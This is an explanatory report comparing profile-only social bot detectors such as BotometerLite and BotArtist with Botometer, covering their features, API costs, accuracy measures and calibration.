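# Detecting social bots from profile data alone or from behavioural data such as Botometer uses: accuracy, cost and independence from the platform

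## What a bot detector can see and how its accuracy is measured

A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. The software may post, repost, reply or follow other accounts. Bot detectors are programs that estimate from an account's data whether it is a bot. Some need only the account's public profile. Others also need its posts, the posts that mention it, or the accounts it is connected to, which someone has to request from the platform. Most of the research concerns Twitter (X since 2023), partly because Twitter used to share data more openly than Facebook, as Yang, Varol and colleagues point out in *Social Bots* (2024).

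Definitions of "bot" differ. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, list eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024, several of which require malice or deception. Their own definition requires only that the account be automated. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reserves "social bot" for accounts that closely imitate people, which excludes crude spam bots. The definitions reviewed in *Exploring social bots* (2024) also differ on whether partial automation is enough. This report counts any fully or partly automated account as a bot, regardless of intent.

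That choice includes many harmless accounts. Ng and Carley's data include @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public-health information during the pandemic, and other bots share news, disaster warnings or new research papers. A high bot score is therefore evidence of automation but little evidence of harm. A researcher who deletes every flagged account from a dataset may well delete the health notices along with the spam.

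### What a program can fetch about one account

X's *User object* documentation uses the account @TwitterDev as its example. A program gets data about the account through an API (application programming interface), a web service that receives requests from programs and returns structured data. One request for the profile returns the user object, the platform's record of that account. It contains the display name, screen name, description, link, location (here "127.0.0.1", the address a computer uses for itself) and creation date (December 14, 2013). It also includes counts of 512,292 followers, 2,038 "friends" (Twitter's word for followed accounts), 3,634 posts and 2,147 likes.

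A detector can work out a lot from this record without making another request. For example, the account has about 251 followers per friend, and its screen name is ten letters long with no digits. According to X's *User object* page, the ID and creation date never change, the description changes now and then, and the post and follower counts change frequently, so it matters when the user object was retrieved.

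Everything else takes further requests:

- The timeline is the list of posts the account has published. X returns at most the latest 3,200, so the oldest 434 posts of @TwitterDev are out of reach. At 200 posts per call, the rest would take 16 calls. Many detectors settle for the latest 200 or so, which is one call.
- Mentions are other people's posts that name the account. X returns the latest 800, up to 100 per page, which makes eight calls at most.
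- The lists of followers and friends come as ID numbers. The older version of the API returned 5,000 per call, so @TwitterDev would need 103 calls for its followers and one for its friends.

The number of calls matters because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts from one client in a given time. X's *Rate limits* gives the example of 900 requests in any 15 minutes. A program that exceeds the limit gets an error message and must wait until the window resets. For follower and friend lists, X long allowed only 15 requests per 15 minutes. At that pace, the 103 follower calls for a single account take about an hour and a half. The newer API version cut the page size to 1,000 IDs, which increases the time to eight and a half hours. Usage charges are separate, so a program can run them up even while staying within X's rate limits.

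### Three classes of cost

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015), in *Fame for sale*, turned these differences into a scheme that later work still uses. They wanted to find fake followers, accounts that dealers create in bulk and sell to people who want to look popular. They bought some themselves, at $13 to $19 per thousand. They collected 49 features from bloggers' rules of thumb and academic spam detection, and sorted them by the data each one needs. The last column below shows what their figures imply for a batch of 10,000 accounts under the rate limits of the time.

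| Class | Data needed | One call returns | Calls for *f* accounts | Calls per minute | Time for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Profile | 100 profiles | *f*/100 | 12 | about 8 minutes |
| B | Timeline | 200 posts of one account | *f* to 16*f* | 12 | 14 hours to 9 days |
| C | Relationships | 5,000 contacts of one account | 2*f* or more, no ceiling | 1 | 14 days or more |

Class B needs at least a hundred times as many calls as class A, because one call can return a hundred profiles but only one account's timeline. Class C needs two lists per account instead of one timeline, and those lists have no maximum length and a far tighter rate limit. De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli (2025), in *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots*, give the extreme example of Barack Obama's account, whose roughly 130 million followers would take some 130,000 calls to list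 at 1,000 IDs each. At 15 calls every 15 minutes, that would take three months.

An account's follower count is class A data because it is in the user object, but the identities of those followers are class C. Calculating the share of an account's friends who follow it back, for example, requires both the friend list and the follower list. The original three classes don't include mentions, but collecting them takes about as much work as collecting a timeline because they too must be fetched one account at a time. A detector belongs to the class of the input that is hardest to collect, so profile-only detectors are class A and behaviour-based detectors are all those above it.

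Profile-only detectors are not fully independent of the platform, because profile data also came from an API. Unlike behavioural detectors, however, they need at most one request for every 100 accounts, and often none. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* that every post collected from Twitter's API included its author's user object, and a repost also included the original author's. Anyone who had stored the posts therefore already had the profiles as they stood on the day of collection.

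Where a profile lookup was still necessary, Twitter's limit around 2019 was 8.6 million accounts per API key per day. Botometer, Indiana University's widely used behaviour-based detector, needed 200 recent posts plus mentions for each account, which limited it to 43,200 accounts per key per day. The roughly 200-fold gap is mostly because profile lookups could be batched.

### From features to a bot score

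Most detectors of both kinds are supervised classifiers, trained on accounts already labelled as bot or human. Each account is described by numerical features, such as follower count, length of screen name or share of posts with a link. A training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features, and researchers then apply the rule to unlabelled accounts.

Bot detectors usually use a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests (does the account have more than 50 friends per follower? is it under a year old?) that ends in "bot" or "human". A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training data, so a random forest trains each tree on a different random draw of the accounts and features. An account's bot score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot, so if 63 of 100 trees do, the score is 0.63.

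The share of accounts with a given score that are bots depends partly on how common bots are in the population being studied. A score of 0.63 therefore does not mean that 63% of accounts with that score are bots. Botometer's users so often mistook the score for a probability that its developers switched to a scale from zero to five, as Yang and colleagues recount in *Social Bots*.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC on 100 accounts

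Suppose a detector scores 100 accounts, 20 of them bots and 80 human, and gives only four different scores, to keep the arithmetic short. To get a yes-or-no answer, the user picks a threshold and flags every account that scores at or above it. The right-hand columns show the results at each threshold.

| Score | Bots | Humans | Precision, flagging from here up | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
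| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 22 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags 24 of the 100 accounts: 16 of the 20 bots and 8 of the 80 humans. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 16/24 or 0.67. Recall is the share of bots that are flagged, 16/20 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so flagging every account would not produce a high F1. Plain accuracy, the share of all accounts classified correctly, is 0.88, but labelling every account human would already give 0.80.

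AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, with ties counting half. The 20 bots and 80 humans make 1,600 pairs. The bot scores higher in 1,362 of them and ties in 172, so the AUC is (1,362 + 86)/1,600, or about 0.91. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

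A detector can have a good AUC but poor precision, which is probably the most important thing to know about these measures for anyone counting bots on a real platform. At 0.6, the detector above flags 80% of bots and 10% of humans. In a sample of 1,000 accounts of which 50 are bots, it would therefore flag 40 bots and 95 humans. That 5% share of bots is roughly what Twitter put forward in 2013 as an upper bound for false and spam accounts among its active users. Precision drops to 0.30 in this sample, while recall and AUC stay the same.

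The threshold is also a judgement call in practice. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) notes that earlier studies set it anywhere from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale. A lower threshold reduces the risk of missing bots but increases the risk of flagging humans. The study took more care than most users do by repeating its own calculation at every tenth of a point from 2.5 to 4.

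For a sense of what published figures look like, Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained a random forest on profile data from 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. It reached a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.89, an F1 of 0.91 and an AUC of 0.98. (Katyal calls these features "behavioral", but all of them come from the user object.)

### In-domain and cross-domain tests

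Katyal's figures come from an in-domain test, in which the test accounts are new to the detector but belong to the same dataset as the training accounts. The standard procedure is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the dataset into five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, rotating until each part has served as the test. This catches a detector that has only memorised its training accounts, but not one that relies on peculiarities of the dataset. In Katyal's dataset, 46% of the humans had Twitter's verified badge, against 1% of the bots. A random forest can use that difference in every fold, but it would be of little help among unverified users.

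A cross-domain test evaluates a detector on a dataset not used in training, which contains different kinds of bots and was often labelled by different people. Scores usually drop. The F1 of Yang and colleagues' profile-only detector fell from 0.94 in cross-validation to 0.77 on unseen datasets, with recall falling furthest, from 0.93 to 0.68. Even 0.77 is somewhat generous, because it was measured at the best threshold for the unseen data, 0.32, rather than the 0.48 that cross-validation pointed to. Someone with new, unlabelled accounts cannot find that better threshold.

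The same team trained on one dataset and tested on another, for every pair of datasets, and the AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. They suspected that the labels contradict each other because each set of annotators had its own standards, and added that 20 profile features may miss what distinguishes the bots in some datasets. Collecting more data per account may not solve the problem. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) found that the emotional tone of bots' posts also varies substantially between datasets. The cross-domain figure is therefore the most useful one for anyone planning to run a detector on new accounts.

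### Accuracy, cost and autonomy

Profile-only and behaviour-based detectors differ in accuracy, cost and autonomy. Accuracy is meant broadly here, whichever measure expresses it. Cost includes API calls, waiting time and money. Autonomy is the ability to run a detector and repeat its results without a live platform API or an outside scoring service.

Independence from the platform gets the least attention in the literature, but a lack of it can spoil a study even while the API is working. In the health-misinformation study, Botometer returned scores for 66.9% of the 96,836 accounts submitted. Most of the other 32,000 or so had been suspended or no longer existed, and the rest were private or had no posts left. A profile-only detector could have scored all of them from user objects saved when the posts were first collected.

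## How profile-only detectors work

### Ferrara's ten features

For *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (2017), Ferrara collected posts about the 2017 French presidential election from some 2 million accounts and wanted to know which were bots. He was most interested in the accounts that had spread "MacronLeaks", a dump of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Because of Twitter's rate limits, Botometer could have scored only a few thousand accounts, and none that Twitter had since suspended. Ferrara therefore built a small detector that needed only the data he already had.

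It used ten fields exactly as Twitter supplied them. Five are counts: posts, followers, friends, likes, and public lists (user-made collections of accounts) that include the account. The other five are yes-or-no settings: whether the profile still has its default design, whether it uses a background image, whether location data is available, whether the account is verified, and whether only approved followers can see its posts.

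Most of these features have a simple rationale. Customising a profile takes effort, so bots are more likely to keep the default. People often post from phones, which can record a location. Bots usually follow many accounts and attract few followers, and other users seldom add them to lists.

Ferrara trained a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A random forest was slightly more accurate in his tests (93% against 92%), but logistic regression ran more than ten times as fast.

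Of the 99,378 accounts that posted about MacronLeaks, the detector labelled 18,324 as bots. On average, these had liked 228 posts and appeared on 7 lists, compared with 13,774 posts and 78 lists for the supposed humans. The comparison is partly circular, because the model had used likes and lists to sort the accounts. Ferrara also looked up the 15 most active bots by hand. By the end of May 2017, Twitter had suspended or quarantined nine of them, and the owners had deleted four more. This evidence is more independent, though Twitter also suspends humans who break its rules.

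### Yang and colleagues' 20 features

Yang and colleagues built a random forest that uses eight of Ferrara's ten fields and twelve features calculated from the same user object. They had also found the location setting helpful, but Twitter stopped providing it in May 2019. Even a profile-only detector can lose an input when the platform changes its API.

Indiana University's Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research (CNetS), which runs Botometer, released the model to the public in September 2020 as BotometerLite. According to CNetS's launch announcement, *Botometer V4* (2020), BotometerLite's scores correlate with Botometer's but are not interchangeable with them, because the two models differ in features, algorithms and training data.

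| Group | Features | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Counts (5) | Posts, followers, friends, likes, lists | Taken directly from the user object |
| Settings (3) | Default design, background image, verified badge | Yes = 1, no = 0 |
| Growth rates (5) | Each of the five counts per hour | Count / account age in hours |
| Ratio (1) | Followers per friend | Followers / max(friends, 1) |
| Text measures (5) | Length of screen name, display name and description; digits in each of the two names | Number of characters |
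| Screen-name likelihood (1) | How typical the character sequences in the screen name are | See below |

The growth rates use an account's age at the time of data collection, or at the time of the post if the user object came with one. The "max" in the ratio takes the larger of two numbers to prevent division by zero, so an account with 500 followers and no friends gets a ratio of 500, the same as if it had one friend.

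Account age is not among the 20 features, because it depends on when a research team collected its data. Suppose one team buys fake followers and saves their profiles a week later, while another saves the profiles of people who joined Twitter years ago. A classifier trained on both datasets would learn to label new accounts as bots, and would fail wherever the bots are old. Yang and colleagues found that including age made the model less accurate. A forest could still recover some of the same information from an account's post count and its posts per hour, since dividing the first by the second gives the account's age.

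The text measures only count characters, so the description "I am a bot" is recorded as a length of 10. Ignoring the wording was a choice, because the user object also contains the description's text. The features that *Exploring social bots* gathered from earlier studies include a check for the word "bot" in the names and description, several readability scores for the description, and the similarity between an account's two names.

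### Screen-name likelihood

The idea for the screen-name feature came from a detector that used only screen names, described in *Its All in a Name* (Beskow and Carley, 2018). Beskow and Carley had studied bots that attacked a research lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and bots that harassed journalists in Yemen. Many of these bots had screen names of 15 random letters and digits, the maximum length Twitter allows. They trained a logistic regression on 200,000 real screen names and 200,000 random strings. Its features were the pairs of neighbouring characters, the shares of capital and lower-case letters, and the entropy, which measures how evenly a string is spread over different characters. The model separated random strings from real names with 99.6% accuracy.

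That figure applies to identifying random names, not to identifying bots. Beskow and Carley ran the detector on a random sample of 433 million posts from the last days of 2017 and the first half of 2018, and it flagged 1.7 million accounts. They inspected 100 of these by hand. Thirteen were no longer available, and they judged the other 87 to be automated.

There are reasons to be a little sceptical of that result. The median flagged account had posted only 54 times in total, which isn't much to judge automation by. Japanese and Arabic were also unusually common among the flagged accounts, while French, Spanish and German were not among the seven languages that made up 99% of the posts. Screen names can contain only Latin letters, digits and underscores, so people who write in Japanese or Arabic can't write their names in their usual script, and some may have ended up with an arbitrary string.

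A name-only detector also misses every bot with an ordinary name. Yang and colleagues therefore made the likelihood of a screen name one of 20 features in their detector. Twitter screen names are written with 63 different characters (upper- and lower-case letters, digits and the underscore), which gives 3,969 possible two-character sequences, or bigrams. The team estimated the likelihood of each bigram from more than 2 million screen names. A name's likelihood is the geometric mean of its bigrams' likelihoods, which is the *n*th root of their product, where *n* is the number of bigrams.

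The name "mark" has three bigrams: "ma", "ar" and "rk". Suppose their likelihoods are 0.008, 0.008 and 0.001 (all likelihoods in this example are invented). Their product is 0.000000064, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.004. For "x7Qz", suppose "x7", "7Q" and "Qz" have likelihoods of 0.00002, 0.00001 and 0.00004. Their geometric mean is 0.00002, 200 times lower than for "mark".

Taking the root makes names of different lengths comparable. Without it, the product shrinks with every extra character, so a long, ordinary name would look less likely than a short, random one. Yang and colleagues decided against using sequences of three or more characters because these would have taken more computing resources for little benefit.

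### Which features raise the score

Ferrara's logistic regression has one weight per feature, so the weights show which features raise the score. Yang and colleagues' forest of 100 trees has no such weights, so they used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP.

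Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, explain SHAP with a medical example. A model gives a disease risk of 80 to people who have both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. A patient with both symptoms is 60 points above the average, and SHAP divides those points between fever and cough.

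SHAP calculates each fact's contribution by adding the facts one at a time. If the fever comes first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, because half of the people with a fever also have a cough. Adding the cough raises it from 40 to 80. Fever therefore gets 20 points and cough gets 40, while the opposite order swaps these values. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each symptom gets 30. The contributions always add up to the difference between the individual prediction and the average one.

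Twenty features can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, far too many to try one by one. Lundberg and colleagues' main contribution was an algorithm that calculates the exact averages for tree-based models without trying every order. It can explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

An invented account, @x7QzKmW4tRb9LpD, illustrates how this applies to bots. Its display name is "Emma Clark" and its description is "Love music and travel". It is 100 days (2,400 hours) old and has 4,800 posts, 60 followers, 1,800 friends, 9,600 likes and no verified badge. The table covers the eight features whose direction Yang and colleagues discuss.

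| Feature | Value | Moves the score towards |
|---|---|---|
| Length of screen name | 15 | Bot |
| Friends | 1,800 | Bot |
| Friends per hour | 1,800 / 2,400 = 0.75 | Bot |
| Followers | 60 | Bot |
| Followers per friend | 60 / 1,800 = 0.03 | Bot |
| Verified badge | No | Bot |
| Likes | 9,600 | Human |
| Likes per hour | 9,600 / 2,400 = 4 | Human |

The other twelve features include the account's two posts per hour, the three digits in its screen name and its description length of 21. Its screen-name likelihood is presumably very low, which should also count towards "bot", since that feature is meant to catch random names.

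The account would probably get a high score, but nobody can work out the score from the table, because how much each feature contributes depends on the others. In an example from Yang and colleagues, having few likes normally suggests that an account is a bot, but this has less effect if the account is gaining followers quickly.

A bot's owner could lower its score by having it like a few thousand posts, since software can like posts as easily as it can publish them.

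The model uses the number of followers in three features: the count, the growth rate and the ratio to friends. SHAP values split the credit among them, so each feature may look less important than followers are overall.

### Choosing the training data

Choosing which data to train on helped Yang and colleagues more than one might expect. They started with the eight labelled datasets that Botometer was trained on at the time. The table shows which of these they used to train the final model.

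| Dataset | Contents | Bots | Humans | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee | Bots that decoy accounts had attracted, plus confirmed humans; the oldest dataset | 15,483 | 14,833 | No |
| pronbots | Bots sharing scam sites | 17,882 | 0 | No |
| vendor-purchased | Fake followers that researchers bought | 1,087 | 0 | No |
| cresci-17 | Spam bots, fake followers and humans | 7,049 | 2,764 | Yes |
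| celebrity | Celebrities | 0 | 5,918 | Yes |
| varol-icwsm | Hand-labelled accounts from across the range of Botometer scores | 733 | 1,495 | Yes |
| botometer-feedback | Hand-labelled accounts that Botometer users had reported | 139 | 380 | Yes |
| political-bots | Political bots that a Twitter user had identified | 62 | 0 | Yes |

Eight datasets can be combined in 255 ways, counting each dataset on its own. Eight of those combinations are useless for training because they contain only bots or only humans. The team trained a forest of 100 trees on each of the other 247 and put every forest through six tests:

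- Four tests measured the AUC on datasets that no forest had trained on. One contained self-declared bots and verified users, one came from the 2018 US midterm elections, one held accounts of varying popularity, and one held Italian accounts that had reposted others.
- One measured the AUC in five-fold cross-validation on the forest's own training data.
- One compared the forest with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts without labels. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors put the accounts in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

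The team then ranked the 247 forests in each test, multiplied each forest's six ranks together and chose the one with the smallest product. They wanted a model that did well in every test, even if it didn't come first in any. Multiplying the ranks is an odd way to find one, because a forest that came first in five tests and last in the sixth would have a product of 247 and beat one that came third in all six, with 729. Adding the ranks would have favoured the consistent forest, with a total of 18 against 252.

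The winning forest was trained on five datasets containing 18,540 accounts, little more than a quarter of the 67,825 accounts in all eight. It beat the forest trained on all eight by a wide margin in some tests. Its AUC on the midterm accounts was 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the other forest. Both did poorly on the Italian accounts, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.57 respectively.

In theory, more training data should help if the labels are correct and all the accounts come from the same population. But these datasets cover different kinds of accounts, and some of their labels seem to contradict each other, as the AUCs below 0.5 suggested. Training on all of them gives the forest contradictory examples.

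Yang and colleagues' results suggest that two datasets, caverlee and pronbots, may explain why the forest trained on everything did worse than the best ones, though they don't single out any dataset themselves. The three best forests all left out these two and otherwise differed only in whether they included the fake followers or the political bots. Caverlee and pronbots together account for 79% of the bots in the eight datasets, so a forest trained on everything learned mostly from bots caught in or before 2011 and from one group of scam accounts. Neither group has much in common with the bots of the 2018 midterms.

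The final selection is also biased, since 5,918 of its 10,557 humans (56%) are celebrities. This may partly explain why the model treats a large following and a verified badge as signs of a human. Relying on those signs is plausible for telling celebrities from bots, but it could count against an ordinary person with 60 followers.

No forest was trained on the four test datasets described as "unseen", but the team used them to choose the best of 247 forests, so the chosen forest's results on them are probably somewhat too high.

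### BotArtist

Yang and colleagues picked their features by hand and used test results to choose their training data. *BotArtist* (2023) also relies on the profile alone, but it trains its detector on nine public datasets and automates the choice of features, algorithm and settings.

The process starts with 49 candidate features and narrows them down with Lasso, a form of linear regression. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error. Lasso minimises the error plus a penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights multiplied by a constant. A feature therefore stays in the model only if it reduces the error by more than its weight adds to the penalty. Otherwise its weight becomes exactly zero and the feature is dropped. A larger constant removes more features.

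If one class is much larger than the other, a model can achieve a low error by mostly predicting the larger class. Undersampling deals with this by discarding random accounts from the larger class until the two are balanced, but the selected features then depend partly on which accounts remain. This matters most when features overlap, as follower count and follower growth do. Lasso tends to keep one of them and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice. BotArtist's pipeline repeats the undersampling ten times and uses five-fold cross-validation, which makes the result less dependent on any one sample.

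Three types of classifier then compete on the remaining features:

- A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that separates bots from humans with the widest possible margin.
- A random forest is the type of model that Yang and colleagues used.
- XGBoost also combines decision trees, but trains them one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Each type has settings that must be chosen before training, such as the number and depth of the trees. The pipeline tries 50 random combinations per type, or 150 in total.

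The last step is to set the threshold. Many classifiers use 0.5 by default, which has no special significance if bots are rare or the scores cluster at one end. BotArtist takes its threshold from the precision-recall curve, which shows the precision and recall at every threshold. But the best point on that curve depends on the accounts used to draw it, so a threshold tuned on the training data may not suit new accounts, as Yang and colleagues found.

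Running lasso before training the classifiers may remove features that they could have used. Lasso is linear, so it selects features by what each adds separately. Forests and XGBoost can also use a feature that is uninformative alone but changes what another feature indicates.

But an automatic pipeline is easy to rerun. If a platform removes a field or someone publishes a new dataset, researchers can repeat the whole selection without rethinking each feature.

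### What a profile leaves out

Profile-only detectors use no information about what an account posts. Two accounts with similar names and counts get similar scores, even if one posts poetry and the other sells fake watches. *Exploring social bots* lists dozens of features that require the timeline, including the share of reposts, the number of links per post, and the share of posts sent from an iPhone, from an Android phone or through the API. The API share is perhaps the most obvious loss, because it is fairly direct evidence of automation.

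A profile also lacks posting times, so it yields only an average posting rate over the account's life. An account that posts every hour on the hour, day and night, has the same average rate as one that posts 24 times every evening.

The average can also hide a burst of activity. Some of the MacronLeaks accounts that Ferrara identified were created in early November 2016, posted for about a week around the US election, and then stayed silent until May. If such an account made 1,000 posts in that first week, its lifetime average six months later would be under six a day. Two user objects saved on different dates would show how much the account posted between those dates, but Yang and colleagues' features use only one.

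Coordination is even harder to detect, because it is a relationship between accounts. Yang and colleagues note in *Social Bots* that coordinated accounts often look normal when inspected individually. The roughly 7,100 bots in the dataset cresci-stock, which posted about company shares, were recognisable as automated because their timelines resembled one another. Yang and colleagues left the dataset out of their training data because a detector that judges accounts one by one can't pick up this similarity. Including it would have labelled thousands of accounts as bots without giving the forest the evidence for those labels.

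Coordinated bots can still have suspicious profiles. The team identified the midterm bots partly by their correlated posting times, but its random forest, using only profile data, separated them from humans almost perfectly.

Profiles can even contain traces of coordination. Ferrara found seven bots whose names ended in "2020" and another seven whose names ended in "_1337", and the midterm bots had suspicious patterns in their creation dates. Finding such patterns requires comparing accounts with each other, which soon becomes slow as accounts are added, because 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs.

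## How Botometer and other behaviour-based detectors work

### From request to score

Botometer, the best-known behaviour-based detector, ran as a live service on top of Twitter's API, to which X ended free access in 2023. It had a website for checking single accounts and an API for checking many. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, explain how a researcher's program got a score from version 4:

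1. The program asked Twitter for the account's user object, its 200 most recent posts and recent posts that mentioned it. This required a Twitter developer key.
2. The program sent all this data to Botometer's API, which required a second key.
3. Botometer converted the data into a list of more than 1,000 numbers, the account's features.
4. Several random forests evaluated the features, with each tree voting "bot" or "human".
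5. Botometer combined the votes and returned an overall score, a score for each type of bot and an estimated probability of automation.

On the website, the user only typed in a screen name and authorised Botometer to fetch the data.

The calculation itself was fast. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) reports that version 4 responded in under a tenth of a second on average when tested with 20 simultaneous jobs. At that speed, Botometer could have scored the 43,200 accounts that Twitter's rate limit allowed per day in little more than an hour, so most of the waiting was due to the rate limit.

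Two hundred posts cover about three months for an account that posts 16 times a week, but less than ten hours for one that posts 500 times a day. A Botometer score therefore described an account's recent behaviour, and could change as new posts replaced old ones in the sample. Accounts that had hardly posted were difficult to score.

### More than 1,000 features

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, list the 1,150 features that Botometer used at the time. They fall into six classes.

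| Class | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | The account itself | Length of screen name; account age |
| Friends | Accounts that it reposts or mentions, or that repost or mention it | Their average number of followers; share with a default profile and picture |
| Network | Connections formed by reposts, mentions and hashtags | Number of accounts in the repost network; share of possible connections that exist |
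| Timing | When the account is active | Time between consecutive posts; time between consecutive reposts |
| Content and language | The wording of posts | Words per post; share of adjectives |
| Sentiment | The emotional tone of posts | Average happiness score of the words; number of emoticons |

Botometer used "friends" to mean accounts that interact with each other, whether or not they follow each other, which differs from Twitter's own use of the word. It could therefore describe an account's social circle without downloading its Twitter follower and friend lists.

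The total is so high because many measurements produce eight features each. The time between posts, for example, yields a minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation and three measures of the distribution's shape. Unlike a profile's average posting rate, these statistics can distinguish an account that posts every hour from one that posts 24 times every evening. If the evening account posts at ten-minute intervals, both accounts have a mean gap of 60 minutes. But the standard deviation is zero for the hourly account and about 240 minutes for the evening one, because it stops posting until the next day.

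Many of the features overlap. In Varol and colleagues' tests, the ten best features gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the full set.

The wording and sentiment features are designed for English posts. For other languages, Botometer offered a second score from a model without those features. Yang and colleagues advise against mixing the two scores in one analysis, because they come from different classifiers.

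Botometer went through four main versions:

| Version | Released | Features | Training datasets | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 1,150 | 1 | First release, under the name BotOrNot |
| 2 | May 2016 | 1,150 | 2 | Newer, hand-labelled accounts |
| 3 | May 2018 | 1,209 | 8 | New features, calibrated scores and a probability of automation |
| 4 | September 2020 | Over 1,000 | 14 | Separate classifiers for different types of bots |

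Version 1 of Botometer had answered more than a million requests by early 2016 (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). By 2020, the service was handling half a million a day.

The new features in version 3 targeted bots that took part in political campaigns. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an account that claims to be on US Eastern time while most of its followers appear to be on Moscow time. Another feature looks for signs that an account deletes its posts. An account that has averaged one post a day for five years but 500 a day for the past two days would be suspicious.

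Some of these features were lost when Twitter stopped providing the time zone and language fields, so Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had to test a variant of version 3 with 49 fewer features. A detector with a thousand features has more left to use when a field disappears, but it also depends on more data that the platform can withdraw.

### From votes to probabilities

A raw bot score is the share of decision trees that classify an account as a bot, which isn't the same as the probability that it is one. The trees' results differ for reasons that have little to do with probability, so among accounts that score 60%, the share of bots may well be far higher or lower than 60%. The training data also contain a much larger share of bots than Twitter does.

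Platt scaling deals with the first problem. It is a logistic regression whose only input is the raw score:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × raw score + *b*))

The numbers *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to accounts with known labels. If the best fit were *a* = 10 and *b* = −5, raw scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would become 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The formula spreads out scores in the middle of the range, where most of Botometer's raw scores were. Users had taken these scores to mean that the classifier was unsure about most accounts. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the accounts, so the AUC stays the same.

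Yang and colleagues checked the calibration by sorting the training accounts into 20 groups by score and comparing each group's average score with its actual share of bots. The two matched much better after calibration. But this only shows that the scores are right for a population with the same share of bots as the training data.

Version 3 therefore also introduced the Complete Automation Probability (CAP), which takes into account how common bots are on Twitter. It uses Bayes' rule, where *S* is the account's score:

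P(bot | *S*) = P(bot) × P(*S* | bot) / P(*S*)

P(*S*) = P(*S* | bot) × P(bot) + P(*S* | human) × (1 − P(bot))

P(bot) is the prior, the share of all accounts that are bots. P(*S* | bot) is how often bots get the score *S*, and P(*S* | human) is how often humans do. P(*S*) is how often the score occurs overall.

Botometer used a prior of 0.15, meaning it assumed that 1,000 accounts would include 150 bots and 850 humans. Suppose 8% of bots and 2% of humans get a certain score. Then 12 bots and 17 humans would get it, and the probability that an account with this score is a bot would be 12/29, or about 0.41. If the classifier had been calibrated on equal numbers of bots and humans, the same evidence would have given a probability of 0.80.

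The CAP depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.05, the probability in this example drops to 0.17. If half the accounts were bots, as might be true of accounts picked out for looking suspicious, it would be 0.80. Yang and colleagues point out that users may know more about the share of bots in their own sample, but Botometer applied a prior of 0.15 to every account.

That number came from Varol and colleagues, who ran Botometer's own models on 14 million accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% of active, English-speaking Twitter accounts were bots. A model trained on older bots gave 9%, and one trained on newer, hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%. The CAP is therefore somewhat circular, because it uses the output of an earlier Botometer to interpret the scores of a later one. Varol and colleagues left out accounts with fewer than 90 posts in three months, so the estimate may not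 hold for less active users.

The developers used the labelled training accounts to estimate how often bots and humans get each score. Counting accounts in score ranges produced abrupt jumps, so they instead fitted smooth curves using Bernstein polynomials, which can be confined to the scores' range of 0 to 1.

According to CNetS, version 4 redefined the CAP as the probability that an account with a certain score *or higher* was automated. In the earlier precision and recall example of 100 accounts, six bots and six humans scored exactly 0.6, so the old definition gives a probability of 0.50. Sixteen bots and eight humans scored 0.6 or more, so the new definition gives 0.67, which is the precision at that threshold.

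The new CAP is useful for choosing a threshold. *Botometer 101* gives the example of a raw score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, which means about 10% of the accounts flagged at that threshold would be human. The old definition is better for judging one account, however, because the new one also reflects accounts with higher scores.

### Version 4's specialised classifiers

Versions 1 to 3 of Botometer treated all bots as one class. To see why this worked poorly on new bots, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another. Humans still got low scores, but many bots no longer got high ones, so recall fell more than precision.

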